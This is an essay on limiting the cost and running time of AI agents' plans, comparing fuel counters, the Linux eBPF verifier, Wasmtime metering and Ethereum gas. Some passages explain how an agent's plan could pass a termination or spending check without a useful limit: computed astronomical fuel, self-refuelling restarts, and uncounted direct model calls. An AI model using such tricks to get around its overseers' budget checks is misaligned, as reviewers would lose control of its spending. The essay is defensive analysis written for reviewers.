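With one unit of fuel, the program makes one model call. With two units, it makes one call and then one for each half of the input, three in total. Each further unit doubles the previous total and adds one, so n units allow 2^n − 1 calls.

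| Fuel | Model calls if fuel limits depth | Model calls if fuel is a shared total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |

### A cost theorem for agents

The same doubling breaks the cost theorem for λ_A, the formal language for agents. The language's bound of $0.20 for twenty rounds at $0.01 each also failed to count paid tools. Liu writes a loop capped at n rounds as fix_n e. The body e receives the current input and a function, here called self, that continues the loop with a cap of n − 1. When the cap reaches zero, the loop returns its current input.

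Liu's cost bound, n times the price of the most expensive call, depends on a theorem that the loop ends after at most n unfoldings (runs of the body), provided that every model call and tool call returns. Liu proves this by induction. The body runs once and calls self at most once, and by hypothesis that call takes at most n − 1 unfoldings, so the total is at most n.

This is correct for the usual agent loop, in which the model picks a tool, reads the result and goes on to the next round. But no rule of λ_A makes a body call self at most once. The typing rule requires only that the body take a function and return another of the same type, for example from text to text. This body meets the requirement:

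```
body(self) = the function that takes x and returns self(self(model(x)))
```

Each unfolding makes one paid call and continues the loop twice. With a cap of twenty there are 1,048,575 unfoldings, as in the table. At $0.01 each they cost $10,485.75, more than 50,000 times the $0.20 that the theorem allows. Liu does not discuss bodies of this kind, but the figure follows from λ_A's typing rule and its rule for unfolding a loop. The program still halts, and the cap limits how deeply the calls nest, but it doesn't limit how many there are.

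Counting one paid call per round can understate the cost by much more than the factor of two that a paid tool adds. Suppose an agent runs for twenty rounds, and in each round it makes one model call and starts another agent that runs for twenty rounds with one call each. The total is 20 × 21 = 420 calls, or $4.20.

Liu compares the bound with the number of calls in five runs, two that compute factorials and three that are agent loops. For the agent loops, Liu also counts a tool call in each round, so the predicted maximum is twice the theorem's. A research agent with a cap of 20 made 15 calls out of a predicted maximum of 40, and no run exceeded its maximum. These runs are evidence that the bound works for ordinary loops, but they don't test a body that calls itself twice.

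A proof assistant would normally catch a gap like this one, and Liu reports having checked much of the theory in Coq. The paper's abstract gives 42 theorems with none left unproved, but a later section gives 43 finished proofs and five statements that Coq accepts without proof. The finished proofs listed include termination but not the cost bound. Liu promises to share the code's address on publication, so readers can't yet check how the Coq version states the termination theorem. It may require that the body call self only once, or it may claim only that the loop halts, which is true without that condition.

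There are two ways to repair the cost theorem. A stricter typing rule could allow at most one call to self in each unfolding. The bound would then be n times the largest number of paid calls in an unfolding, times the highest price of a call. Alternatively, n could be a shared total that every paid call reduces, which works for any body.

Under Liu's formal rule, a loop with a cap of zero returns its current input as an ordinary result, so a reviewer also cannot tell from the result that the cap ended the run. Liu's introductory overview instead describes an undefined result. In a survey of 835 agent configurations from GitHub, Liu's checking tool found 95 that had a cap on rounds but no other visible way to stop, so the cap ends every run of those agents.

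### Where the number comes from

Fuel is an ordinary number, so a program can compute it. A plan that starts with `fuel = 2^(2^N)` is certain to halt, but for N = 10 the fuel is a 309-digit number. Owens and colleagues suggest setting the clock to a very large number when running their interpreter on test programs. This is sensible for tests, where the clock only has to be large enough not to interrupt the program. But an agent that did the same in a plan would satisfy a termination checker without giving the reviewer a useful limit. The reviewer needs a literal number, such as 2,000, or a formula with variables that they can fill in before the run.

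A plan can also give itself more fuel later. Suppose it responds to `OUT_OF_FUEL` by restarting with twice as much, up to thirty times. Every attempt has a limit, but if the first has 1,000 units, the last has more than a trillion. A reviewer therefore has to find every place where the plan sets the counter.

Kumar and Myreen defined interpreters whose calls share a single total of fuel. To prove that such an interpreter halts, they had to show that no call returns more fuel than it received, which is hard to prove before the definition is complete. They therefore wrapped the recursive call in a small function that compares the returned fuel with the original amount and keeps the smaller. Once the definition was complete, they proved that the fuel never increases, so the wrapper has no effect and they could remove it. If a plan runs smaller plans written by other agents, it would be safer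 to leave the wrapper in, because nobody has proved that those plans return no more fuel than they received.

### The inbox plan with 2,000 calls

To give the inbox plan a shared total, its author can send every model call through one function:

```
fuel = 2000

ask(prompt, text):
    if fuel = 0: stop the plan and report OUT_OF_FUEL
    fuel = fuel − 1
    return model(prompt, text)
```

The plan then uses `ask` wherever it used `model`. It can make at most 2,000 calls at $0.009 each, so it costs at most $18, however many messages there are. The call limit is enough for inboxes of up to 62 messages.

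| Messages | Calls needed | Outcome | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | finishes | $11.48 |
| 62 | 1,953 | finishes | $17.58 |
| 63 | 2,016 | stops 16 comparisons short | $18.00 |
| 5,000 | 12,502,500 | stops after 2,000 summaries | $18.00 |

The plan spends all $18 on the 5,000 messages without making any comparisons. The author can prevent this with a free check at the top that computes N(N+1)/2 and stops the plan from running if the result exceeds 2,000. A plan that keeps comparing until the grouping looks right can't include such a check, so only the `OUT_OF_FUEL` report protects against mistaking an unfinished result for a complete one.

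The $18 figure is also correct only if no call costs more than $0.009, which would be false if the plan kept adding earlier replies to its prompts. The limit on the number of calls holds only if every call goes through the counter. A line that calls `model` directly isn't counted, and inside a loop it could make thousands of calls. The reviewer has to check every line for such calls unless the system that runs the plan does the counting. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, does its own counting with a counter that it also calls fuel.

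## Instruction limits: a counter kept by the system that runs the program

If the system that runs a program does the counting, the program's author can't leave a model call uncounted or reset the counter midway. The system can count before the run, by working through the program and refusing it if this takes too many steps. It can also count during the run and stop the program when it reaches its limit. A count made before the run is the number of instructions a checker has examined, and the program can execute far more than that.

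### The Linux verifier

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program that hangs inside it can hang the whole machine. Linux still lets administrators load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. They compile these programs to a simple instruction set called eBPF, and the kernel's verifier examines each program before it can run.

According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier starts at the first instruction and follows every possible path, simulating each instruction and recording its effect on the registers and the stack. When a branch depends on the contents of a network packet, the verifier simulates both outcomes. *bpf design QA*, also in the kernel documentation, gives a limit of one million examined instructions, and a program that needs more can't be loaded.

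At first the verifier accepted no loops, so programmers copied out a loop's body as many times as they needed it. Since version 5.3 of the kernel (2019), it has accepted a loop if it can simulate every round to the end. The instructions simulated in each round count towards the limit. In an example from eBPF Docs, a loop with up to 100 rounds, a body of 20 instructions and a few branches uses up a few thousand of the million instructions allowed.

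This check also limits how long the program can run. The verifier follows every path to its end, so a run can't execute more of the program's own instructions than the verifier examined. A million instructions take a millisecond at a billion instructions per second.

The disadvantage is that the verifier refuses many programs that would run quickly. A program with twenty independent "if"s in a row performs only twenty tests per run, but it has 2^20 possible paths, slightly more than a million. The verifier can merge paths that leave the program in equivalent states, but it doesn't always recognise these states. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 changes that the developers of three eBPF projects made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. Two programs in BMC, a cache for the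 Memcached storage system, had to be divided into seven, although Linux has since raised the limit.

### A loop that the verifier does not follow

Simulating every round also makes the check slow. In 2021 the developer Joanne Koong proposed a helper called `bpf_loop`. Helpers are kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. The verifier checks what a program passes to a helper but doesn't examine the helper's code. The call `bpf_loop(1000, f)` runs the function f a thousand times. The verifier still examines f, but it doesn't need to simulate every round because the helper will stop after a thousand. Corbet (2021) reports in *A different approach to BPF loops* that the time to check one program fell from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds. He expected that the worst-case number of instructions would be easy to calculate, and that this, with the limit on stack depth, would prevent nested loops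 from running almost forever.

In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) describe a program with nested calls to `bpf_loop` that the eBPF verifier accepted and that they ran for 800 seconds. They calculate that with more nesting, and with programs that hand over to other programs, they could make one run for millions of years. It would hold a kernel lock that other parts of the system are waiting on the whole time.

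Sahu gave a simpler example in slides for a 2023 conference talk. An outer loop of 1,000 rounds contains an inner loop of 100,000 rounds, and each inner round prints a greeting. The program takes about two minutes, or 1.2 microseconds per greeting. At that speed, three nested loops of 100,000 rounds each would take 38 years, and four would take 3.8 million years. Each extra level of nesting multiplies the running time by 100,000 but adds only a few instructions for the verifier to examine.

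When the verifier simulated every round of a loop, its proof that a program halts also limited how long the program could run. With `bpf_loop`, the proof relies on the fixed number of rounds, and the check does not multiply the rounds of nested loops together. *BeePL* (2025) aims to give eBPF programs a more rigorous foundation than the verifier provides, and guaranteed termination is among the properties it formalises, but the 800-second program is also guaranteed to terminate.

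### Stopping a program that has passed the check

Jia and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the kernel should enforce a time limit while a program runs. The kernel can't simply abort the program, though, because the program may be holding a lock or memory that the rest of the kernel needs.

Rex runs kernel programs without the verifier. Programmers write in a restricted form of the Rust language, whose compiler checks memory safety, and a timer on each processor limits running time. When the timer fires, it checks how long the current program has been running. If the program has exceeded its time, the timer redirects it to code that releases its locks and other resources, which Rex records as the program acquires them. Rex then removes the program from the kernel, along with the data tables it used and any other programs that share them, because the tables may be inconsistent.

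The timer adds little overhead. An empty program took 42.6 nanoseconds in Rex and 42.1 in eBPF, and a Rex version of BMC handled slightly more requests per second than the original. But if the timer fires while a helper is running, Rex waits for the helper to return, because stopping a kernel function halfway could corrupt the kernel's data. A slow or stuck helper can therefore run past the time limit. Rex omits the `bpf_loop` helper, which Rust programs don't need.

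Other proposals keep the verifier. *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination*, which Sahu sent to the kernel's developers in April 2025, notes that the verifier ensures termination but the total execution time "is not bounded". To stop a program, the kernel would replace its calls to `bpf_loop` and other slow helpers with stubs that return at once. The program would then run quickly through its remaining instructions and release its resources, as the verifier has already checked it will. In a later version, Sahu and Chintamaneni use the kernel's existing detector for stuck processors to trigger the replacement. This version needs at least one free processor, so it can't work if slow programs have occupied them all.

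A reviewer might prefer to predict a program's running time rather than stop the program when it runs too long. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes an estimator that combines program analysis with measurements to give a range for the running time. The author reports that the actual times fell within the range. Such a range would help an administrator decide whether to install a program, but it is a sound bound only if it holds for every run, including runs with inputs and loads that nobody measured.

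The verifier's limits still apply. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes how these limits restrict the design of a new language for security rules and states that they prevent eBPF programs from hanging the kernel. The 800-second program contradicts that statement, at least for the versions of Linux that Jia and colleagues tested.

### Counting while the program runs

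In the comments under Corbet's article, one reader asked why the kernel needed a verifier when it could count instructions as a program ran. Another pointed out that a run-time check doesn't have to solve the halting problem. The main objection was that counting would slow programs down, and some eBPF programs run for every packet that arrives. The slowdown matters much less for an agent's plan, which spends most of its time waiting for a model.

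Starlark, a Python-like language that Google designed for configuring software builds, normally allows neither `while` loops nor recursion, and a program can't change a list while looping over it. Its programs always halt, but nested loops can keep them running for years. The Go implementation of Starlark therefore counts the steps its interpreter performs, and the application that embeds it can set a maximum at which the interpreter cancels the program. What counts as a step may change between versions, so a program that finishes within the limit under one version may exceed it under the next.

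An interpreter handles instructions one at a time, so it can easily count them. Wasmtime instead compiles programs from WebAssembly, a portable instruction set, into machine code that the processor executes directly. To count anything, Wasmtime has to insert extra instructions into that code. Its *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to do this.

With fuel, the inserted instructions subtract from a counter as the program runs. Each WebAssembly instruction uses one unit of fuel, apart from a few special ones, according to a participant in the Bytecode Alliance's public chat (*Stream*, 2022). The application can also set different amounts for different instructions, as gas metering does. With epochs, the application raises a number at regular intervals, such as once a second, and the inserted instructions check whether it has reached a deadline. In both cases, the application can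 end the program, or pause it and decide later whether to let it continue.

The simplest mechanism is a wall-clock timeout, which stops the program after a fixed amount of elapsed time and works for any language.

| | What it counts | Cost in speed | Same stopping point every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlark step limit | steps of the interpreter | small, since the interpreter handles each step anyway | yes, for the same data |
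| Wasmtime fuel | WebAssembly instructions | higher than for epochs | yes, for the same data |
| Wasmtime epochs | time, in intervals set by the application | about 10% | no |
| Wall-clock timeout | elapsed time, including waiting | almost none | no |

A reproducible stopping point makes a trial run more informative. If a plan finishes within 10,000 units of fuel in a test, it will do so again, even on a slower or busier machine. With a one-minute epoch limit, it might finish in the test and fail in real use. But fuel use is reproducible only if the program receives the same data each time. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* advises keeping programs away from clocks and file systems, and fixing how the machine represents the result of an invalid calculation. Model replies are harder to control, because the same prompt can produce different replies. The inbox plan makes the same number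 of calls whatever the model replies, but a plan that chooses its next step from each reply may use a different amount of fuel in every run.

A program uses no fuel while it waits for a model. An epoch deadline cannot interrupt it during the wait either, because the checks are in the program's own code and take effect only when that code resumes. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* therefore recommends also placing a timeout around the whole execution.

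A timeout limits spending only indirectly. Suppose the inbox plan has one hour and each call takes five seconds. Running one call at a time, it can make 720 calls, which cost at most $6.48. Running sixteen at once, it can make 11,520, which cost at most $103.68. If the provider releases a model that replies in one second, the plan, still running sixteen calls at once, can make 57,600 calls in the same hour and spend up to $518.40. To convert a timeout into dollars, a reviewer has to know the shortest time a call can take and how many calls can run at once.

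### One step can hide a large job

Starlark and Wasmtime count the program's own instructions. When the program calls a function that the application provides, they normally count the call but not the work the function does. In Starlark, sorting a list of a million items happens inside a single step. The work done by `bpf_loop` similarly fell outside the verifier's limit.

Matching regular expressions can hide far more work. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, which an agent's plan might use to find invoice numbers in messages. Many libraries match these patterns by backtracking, which means trying one way to fit the pattern to the text and, if that fails, going back to try another. The number of ways is finite, so the search always halts.

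The pattern `(a+)+b` matches one or more groups, each made of one or more a's, followed by a b. The text "aaa" can be divided into groups in four ways: aaa, aa then a, a then aa, and a then a then a. A simple backtracking engine tries all four and finds no b after any of them. It also tries groups that cover only the first letter or the first two, which adds three more attempts. For n letters the total is 2^n − 1, as in the doubling program, counting only the attempts that start at the first letter. On a text of 89 a's, the engine would run for billions of years, while a counter outside it would record one step. An engine that first checked whether the text contained a b would avoid the problem here, but not for every pattern of this kind.

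Much slower growth is enough to cause serious damage. On 2 July 2019 a single regular expression brought down the main services of Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the problem to a part of the expression equivalent to `.*.*=.*`. This matches any characters, then any characters again, then an equals sign and any characters after it. The engine takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps with twenty x's after the equals sign. It takes 4,067 steps to find that twenty x's with no equals sign don't match.

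When there is no equals sign, the engine tries every way of dividing the text between the first two `.*`, from every starting position. That makes 1,771 combinations for 20 characters and 1.3 billion for 2,000. The number grows with the cube of the length, which is far slower than exponential growth. Cloudflare was running the expression on its customers' web traffic.

The expression belonged to a firewall rule against a common type of attack on websites. A colleague had approved the change, and it had passed automated tests, which checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests but not how much processor time it used. The rule was in a trial mode that couldn't block anything, but the servers still had to run it to record what it would have blocked. Cloudflare deployed it at 13:42, and it was active worldwide within seconds. Processors across the network reached almost 100% use, visitors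 to customers' websites saw error pages, and the company's traffic fell by about 80%.

A protection against regular expressions that use too much processor time would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while revising the firewall to use less processor time. At 14:02 the team proposed switching off the firewall everywhere. This took until 14:07, partly because the outage had also cut staff off from the company's control panel. As with the kernel patch that needs a free processor, the means of stopping the program depended on the system that the program had overloaded. Traffic was back to normal at 14:09, 27 minutes after the deployment.

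Cloudflare restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and planned to replace its matching engine with one that guarantees a limit on running time. Such engines rely on a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. The engine keeps a set of all the positions in the pattern that the text so far could have reached, and updates this set once for each character, instead of trying the possibilities one after another. Graham-Cumming's diagram of `.*.*=.*` has five positions, so a text of 2,000 characters needs at most about 10,000 position updates. With an engine like this, the system running a plan could use the lengths of the pattern and the text to calculate the maximum work a match can take before starting the match.

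### The inbox plan with a million steps

An instruction counter misses more of the work in a model call than in a regular expression, because the provider's computers do the work and the local counter records only the few instructions that send the request and store the reply. Suppose the inbox plan takes about 10 steps for each call, including its share of the loop steps, and the system stops it after 1,000,000 steps. It can then make 100,000 calls, which cost at most $900.

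| Messages | Steps needed | Outcome | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12,750 | finishes | $11.48 |
| 446 | 996,810 | finishes | $897.13 |
| 447 | 1,001,280 | stops 128 comparisons short | $900.00 |
| 5,000 | 125,025,000 | stops after 100,000 calls | $900.00 |

With 5,000 messages, the plan completes all the summaries but less than 1% of the comparisons.

A check before the run, like the Linux verifier's, would avoid this waste. It would have to reject the plan as written, because the list could have any length. If the plan stated a maximum of 446 messages, the checker could simulate all 996,810 steps and accept it. With a maximum of 5,000, it would reject the plan before the first model call. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, similarly estimates how much computation validation rules could require before accepting them.

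The $900 figure is based on 10 steps per call. If the agent writes more compact loops that need only 4 steps per call, the same limit allows 250,000 calls and a bill of $2,250, although the plan does the same thing. To cap the bill at $18 at 10 steps per call, the reviewer could lower the limit to 20,000 steps. That would also stop a plan that used 25,000 steps to sort attachments by file type and never called a model.

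The application could also provide a function, `summarise_all`, that takes the whole list of messages and makes one model call for each. A plan could then summarise 5,000 messages for up to $45, and the counter would record one call. If another function compared every pair of messages, a plan using it could finish within about 20 steps and cost up to $112,500.

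## Gas metering: a price for each operation and a prepaid limit

Gas metering gives each operation a price in a unit called gas. A step counter can't limit spending if it counts an addition and a function that makes 5,000 model calls as one step each. Whoever starts a program buys an allowance of gas, and each operation deducts its price from that allowance. The program stops when the allowance can't cover the next operation.

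The best-known example is Ethereum, a public ledger. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of it. People can store programs called smart contracts on the ledger and run them by sending transactions. Every node repeats each run to check the result, so a contract that looped forever would hang the whole network. Ethereum's language still allows endless loops, so the network uses gas to stop them.

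### One transaction

*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) adds up the gas, at the prices of the time, for a contract that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result.

| Operation | Gas |
|---|---|
| Base charge for any transaction | 21,000 |
| Load the numbers 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Multiply them | 5 |
| Load the number of the storage location | 3 |
| Store the result in an empty location | 20,000 |
| Total | 41,014 |

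The storage operation costs thousands of times more than the multiplication, partly because every node has to keep the new value.

The sender of a transaction chooses a gas limit and the highest price they will pay per unit of gas. The transaction can cost at most the product of the two. Prices are in gwei, which are billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Suppose the sender sets a limit of 50,000 gas and a price of 9.1 gwei, the median in late 2019. They can pay at most 455,000 gwei, or 6.6 cents at the rate of $145 per ether that Perez and Livshits use. The contract needs only 41,014 gas, so the sender pays 5.4 cents and keeps the rest. Today the price per unit rises and falls with demand, but the sender never pays more than their maximum.

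With a limit of 41,000, the contract has 19,986 gas left when it reaches the storage operation, which costs 20,000. The nodes stop the run, undo any changes it has made and charge for all 41,000 units. The sender again pays 5.4 cents, but the ledger doesn't contain the result. A contract can also stop itself with a special instruction, which undoes its changes too but returns the unused gas to the sender, as Heimbach and Babel (2026) explain in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*. If a contract checks a request first and stops because something is wrong, the sender therefore pays little more than the base charge.

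The nodes undo the changes because a half-finished run could leave the ledger in a bad state, for example with money taken from one account but not yet added to another. The nodes keep the fee because they have already done the work. If failed transactions were free, anyone could keep the network busy by sending transactions that were bound to fail.

### Why gas stops endless loops

The shortest endless loop in Ethereum's language has three instructions, which mark a position, load that position and jump back to it. Each round uses 12 gas. With a limit of 50,000 gas, the base charge leaves 29,000, so the loop completes 2,416 rounds and stops during the next one. Every endless loop eventually runs out of gas, because the only free instructions end a contract's run. The remaining gas works like a ranking function because it falls with every step. However, nobody has to find it or prove anything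 about the program, and it works even for programs that would otherwise never halt.

The sender also doesn't need to read the contract to know the maximum charge, because that charge depends only on the gas limit and price the sender chooses.

The network restricts the gas limit a sender can choose. Nodes process transactions in batches called blocks, one every 12 seconds. Each block also has a gas limit, which rose from 30 million to 60 million during 2025. A single transaction could once use all of a block's gas, but since an upgrade in December 2025, nodes have rejected any transaction with a limit above 16,777,216 gas (2^24) without running it. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed this cap in *EIP-7825* (an Ethereum Improvement Proposal) to make the time to check a block more predictable. Anyone who needs more gas has to split the job into several transactions. *Capping Transaction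 Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would have cost the worst-affected user less than 0.27 ether over that period. With the cap, the three-instruction loop can run for about 1.4 million rounds, which takes a fraction of a second.

### Underpriced operations

The gas limit always caps the sender's bill, because the network calculates the bill from the gas used. It bounds the nodes' use of processor time, memory and disk access only if the price list reflects that use. The designers of the original list aimed for one unit of gas per microsecond of work, but some of their prices were far too low.

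In September 2016 attackers flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly requested the size of other contracts' code. Each request cost 20 gas but could force a node to read from its disk. A transaction with 4 million gas could make nearly 200,000 requests, which would take 44 seconds at the 221-microsecond average that Perez and Livshits later measured. When they replayed the attack on a rented server, the malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an ordinary one. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

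A second attack soon followed, using SUICIDE, an instruction that deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to any address. The instruction was free, and it created a new account if the address didn't have one. The attackers created so many accounts that nodes ran short of memory.

*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the prices of the operations that read from disk. The price of a code-size request went from 20 to 700 gas, which cuts the 200,000 requests to about 5,700 and the 44 seconds to just over one. The price of SUICIDE, now called SELFDESTRUCT, went from 0 to 5,000, plus 25,000 if it creates an account. Buterin based the new prices on a target of at most 8 megabytes of data read per block.

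### Searching for slow programs

Perez and Livshits looked for other operations like these by replaying two and a half months of transactions from 2018 and timing each instruction. Division took about five times as long as multiplication but cost the same 5 gas. The differences were much larger for instructions that might read from disk. BLOCKHASH, which looks up a recent block, cost 20 gas and took 768 microseconds on average, about 400 times as long per unit of gas as division. Times also depended on what a node had done recently. In one test, large contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they needed was still in memory, so no single price could have been right in both cases.

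They then searched for the slowest program that a given amount of gas could run. A genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on evolution) generated random valid programs of about 4,000 instructions, favouring instructions that were slow for the gas they used. It ran the programs, combined parts of the slowest, changed some instructions at random and repeated. Their server processed an average transaction at about 20 million gas per second. It processed the first generation of programs at about 1.25 million gas per second, and generation 243 at 107,000. At that speed, a block with 9.9 million gas took 93 seconds to process, while an ordinary block of that size would have taken half a second. A new block arrived about every 13 seconds.

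The programs also slowed down other versions of the Ethereum software. On the same server, 10 million gas bought 76 seconds of running time in geth, the most widely used version, and 47 seconds in Parity. On a more powerful machine, Parity took 18 seconds. The researchers estimated that each second of delay would cost an attacker less than 6 cents. They didn't attack the live network, and they couldn't tell how many nodes ran on hardware as modest as their server. They reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation in October 2019 and received a $5,000 reward. The developers of geth were already working on faster storage access, and with their improvements the same programs took 3.3 seconds, although the gas prices and the gas limit were unchanged.

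### Repricing since 2019

Ethereum has raised the prices of these operations several times since then. According to the security firm ChainSecurity, EIP-1884 quadrupled the price of reading a stored value in 2019. In 2021, EIP-2929 set a high price for the first time a transaction reads a piece of data and a low price for repeated reads, when the data is already in memory. Reading a stored value now costs 2,100 gas the first time and 100 gas the second time.

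Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) propose the next increase in *EIP-8038*. To time an operation, they fill test blocks with it, repeated different numbers of times, and run them on each version of the Ethereum software. In general, the slowest version sets the price for the whole network, unless its developers can make it faster. They convert times to gas at 75 million units per second, so a price of 3,000 gas allows 40 microseconds. The table shows what the first read in a transaction has cost.

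| Operation | Before the attacks | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | EIP-8038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Read an account's balance | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Read the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,100 |

Ethereum's stored data keeps growing, which makes each lookup slower, so a price that was once correct becomes too low. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, recommends treating gas prices as estimates that need regular measurement. Accurate prices also matter more as blocks get larger. Beiko (2026), in *Soldøgn Interop Recap*, reports that developers agreed on a block limit of at least 200 million gas after the next upgrade, called Glamsterdam. That is more than three times the limit of late 2025, so a block full of underpriced operations would take more than three times as long to run.

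Time is the wrong measure for new storage, because a node writes a value in a moment but then has to keep it indefinitely. Heimbach and Babel describe a contract on Base, a cheaper network that uses Ethereum's language and gas prices. In 2025 the contract was involved in 0.03% of Base's transactions but caused 12% of the growth in the network's stored data. Glamsterdam therefore includes another proposal, EIP-8037, which raises the price of creating new data and counts it separately from other gas.

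In late November 2026 Ethereum's developers decided to keep EIP-8037 as written and to activate Glamsterdam on a test network on 15 December, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). They didn't set a date for the main network, but CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* gives a forecast of late January or early February. Developers had cancelled an earlier test in October after ChainSecurity warned that the new prices could affect contracts already on the ledger. The price of creating a contract, for example, rises from 32,000 to 183,600 gas. One Ethereum Foundation developer estimates that the changes could affect around 15,000 contracts.

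A gas limit that is ample at one set of prices can be too low when prices change. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a test that replayed past transactions at the new prices. Most gave the same result. Some ran out of gas but would have finished with a higher limit, and a few failed even with a much higher one. The contracts that failed usually had a fixed amount of gas written into their code, such as 2,300 units for receiving a payment. A similar problem arose with EIP-150 in 2016, when many contracts had been written on the assumption that calling another contract cost 40 gas.

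### What the limit doesn't tell the sender

Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, distinguish the budget allotted to a program, the bound that a checker computes from the program's text, and the amount a run actually uses. A program passes their check only if its bound is within the budget, and they prove that, for programs without recursion, no run uses more than the bound. A gas limit is only a budget. A sender who sets a limit of 50,000 gas knows that they can't lose more than 6.6 cents, but the contract might need 41,014 gas or 5 million. The limit doesn't show whether the contract will finish, or how much of the allowance it will use if it does.

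Some tools compute a bound on gas from a contract's code, but wallets usually rely on a trial run. A node runs the transaction on its current copy of the ledger, discards the changes and reports the lowest limit that would have been enough. The result is accurate for that copy, but other people's transactions can change the ledger before the real run.

The contract that stores 6 can fail this way. Suppose its storage location already holds 7. Overwriting an existing value cost 5,000 gas at the time, compared with 20,000 for filling an empty location, so the trial run uses 26,014 gas. The sender adds 50% for safety and sets a limit of 39,021. Before the transaction runs, somebody else's transaction resets the location to zero. The contract now needs 41,014 gas, so it runs out, and the sender pays for 39,021 units even though the 6 is not stored.

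To measure how often gas estimates change, Heimbach and Babel took transactions from September 2025 and estimated each one's gas on up to 21 earlier versions of the ledger, going back 20 blocks. The estimates varied for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base, although 20 blocks take about four minutes on Ethereum and only 40 seconds on Base. The standard deviation of a transaction's estimates was less than 3% of their average for 95% of transactions on Ethereum, but over 40% for one in twenty on Base. On Base, estimates never varied for simple payments, but they did for more than half of trading and lending transactions.

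A sender can reduce the risk of running out of gas by setting a limit well above the estimate, because Ethereum returns unused gas. Some newer networks charge for the whole limit, so senders there pay for the safety margin. On either kind of network, a higher limit is a worse guide to how much gas the transaction will use. A limit of ten times the estimate guarantees only that the transaction will use no more than ten times the estimated gas.

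### A $20 limit on the inbox plan

A system that runs agents' plans can meter them in dollars, using a price list for model calls and any paid tools. Suppose it charges the inbox plan $0.009 before each call and stops the plan when the next call would take the total over $20. The limit covers 2,222 calls.

| Messages | Calls needed | Outcome | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | finishes | $11.48 |
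| 66 | 2,211 | finishes | $19.90 |
| 67 | 2,278 | stops 56 comparisons short | $20.00 |
| 5,000 | 12,502,500 | stops after 2,222 summaries | $20.00 |

With 5,000 messages, the $20 runs out before the first comparison, just as the 2,000 units of fuel did, and the reviewer cannot tell from the limit that this will happen.

Refunding the unused part of each charge would barely improve the result. A typical call costs $0.001 by the earlier estimate, so the plan can make 19,992 calls before it has less than $0.009 left. Those calls cover all the summaries and about 0.1% of the comparisons.

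A trial run is less useful for the inbox plan than for a smart contract. An Ethereum node can simulate a transaction for free, but the agent has to pay for a model call to see the reply, so a full trial costs as much as the real run. The inbox can also change between the two runs. If a trial on 66 messages costs $19.90 and one more message arrives before the reviewer approves the plan, the real run will spend $20 and stop without finishing. The agent can avoid this by fixing the list of messages when it submits the plan.

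If the price list mistakenly gives a paid search tool a price of zero, as Ethereum's did for SUICIDE, a plan can spend any amount on that tool while the meter shows $20 or less. A free action with serious consequences, such as sending an email, also needs a limit, but a price in dollars is a poor way to set one. A price of $1 per email would cap emails at 20, but each email would then use up money meant for model calls. It is simpler to follow EIP-8037 and count dollars and emails separately, for example with limits of $20 and 50 emails.

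The list also needs updating when the provider changes its prices. If the provider doubled them, an updated meter would stop the plan after 1,111 calls, and a $20 limit that had covered 66 messages would cover only 46. A meter that still used the old prices would allow 2,222 calls, which could cost almost $40.

### Undoing a plan

Ethereum can undo a failed run because a contract can change only the ledger, and the nodes still have the old values. The sender can safely try again with a higher limit, since the fee is the only lasting effect of the first attempt. An agent's plan can be undone in the same way if it changes only data that the system controls. If the inbox plan archived duplicates and the system recorded each move, the system could put every message back when the money ran out.

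Stopping a plan at its spending limit can't take back emails it has already sent. Suppose the plan sends an acknowledgement after each summary. By the time the $20 runs out, 2,222 people have received one. If the reviewer raises the limit and restarts the plan from the beginning, the same people receive a second.

To avoid this, the plan can keep its emails in a list and send them only after the last comparison. If the allowance runs out first, no emails have gone out and a second run does no harm. The system should also set aside enough of the allowance to cover the sending, or the plan could still stop halfway through the list. Delaying the emails doesn't work if a later step depends on a reply, such as a customer's answer about which of two invoices they mean.

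Undoing everything would be a mistake for the model calls, because the 2,222 summaries cost up to $20 and remain valid after the plan stops. If the system saves them, a second run can start with message 2,223. On Ethereum, the sender would have to pay for all of them again unless the work had been split into several transactions that each saved their own results. Saving the summaries makes little difference to the total bill here, because the remaining calls would still cost up to $112,500.

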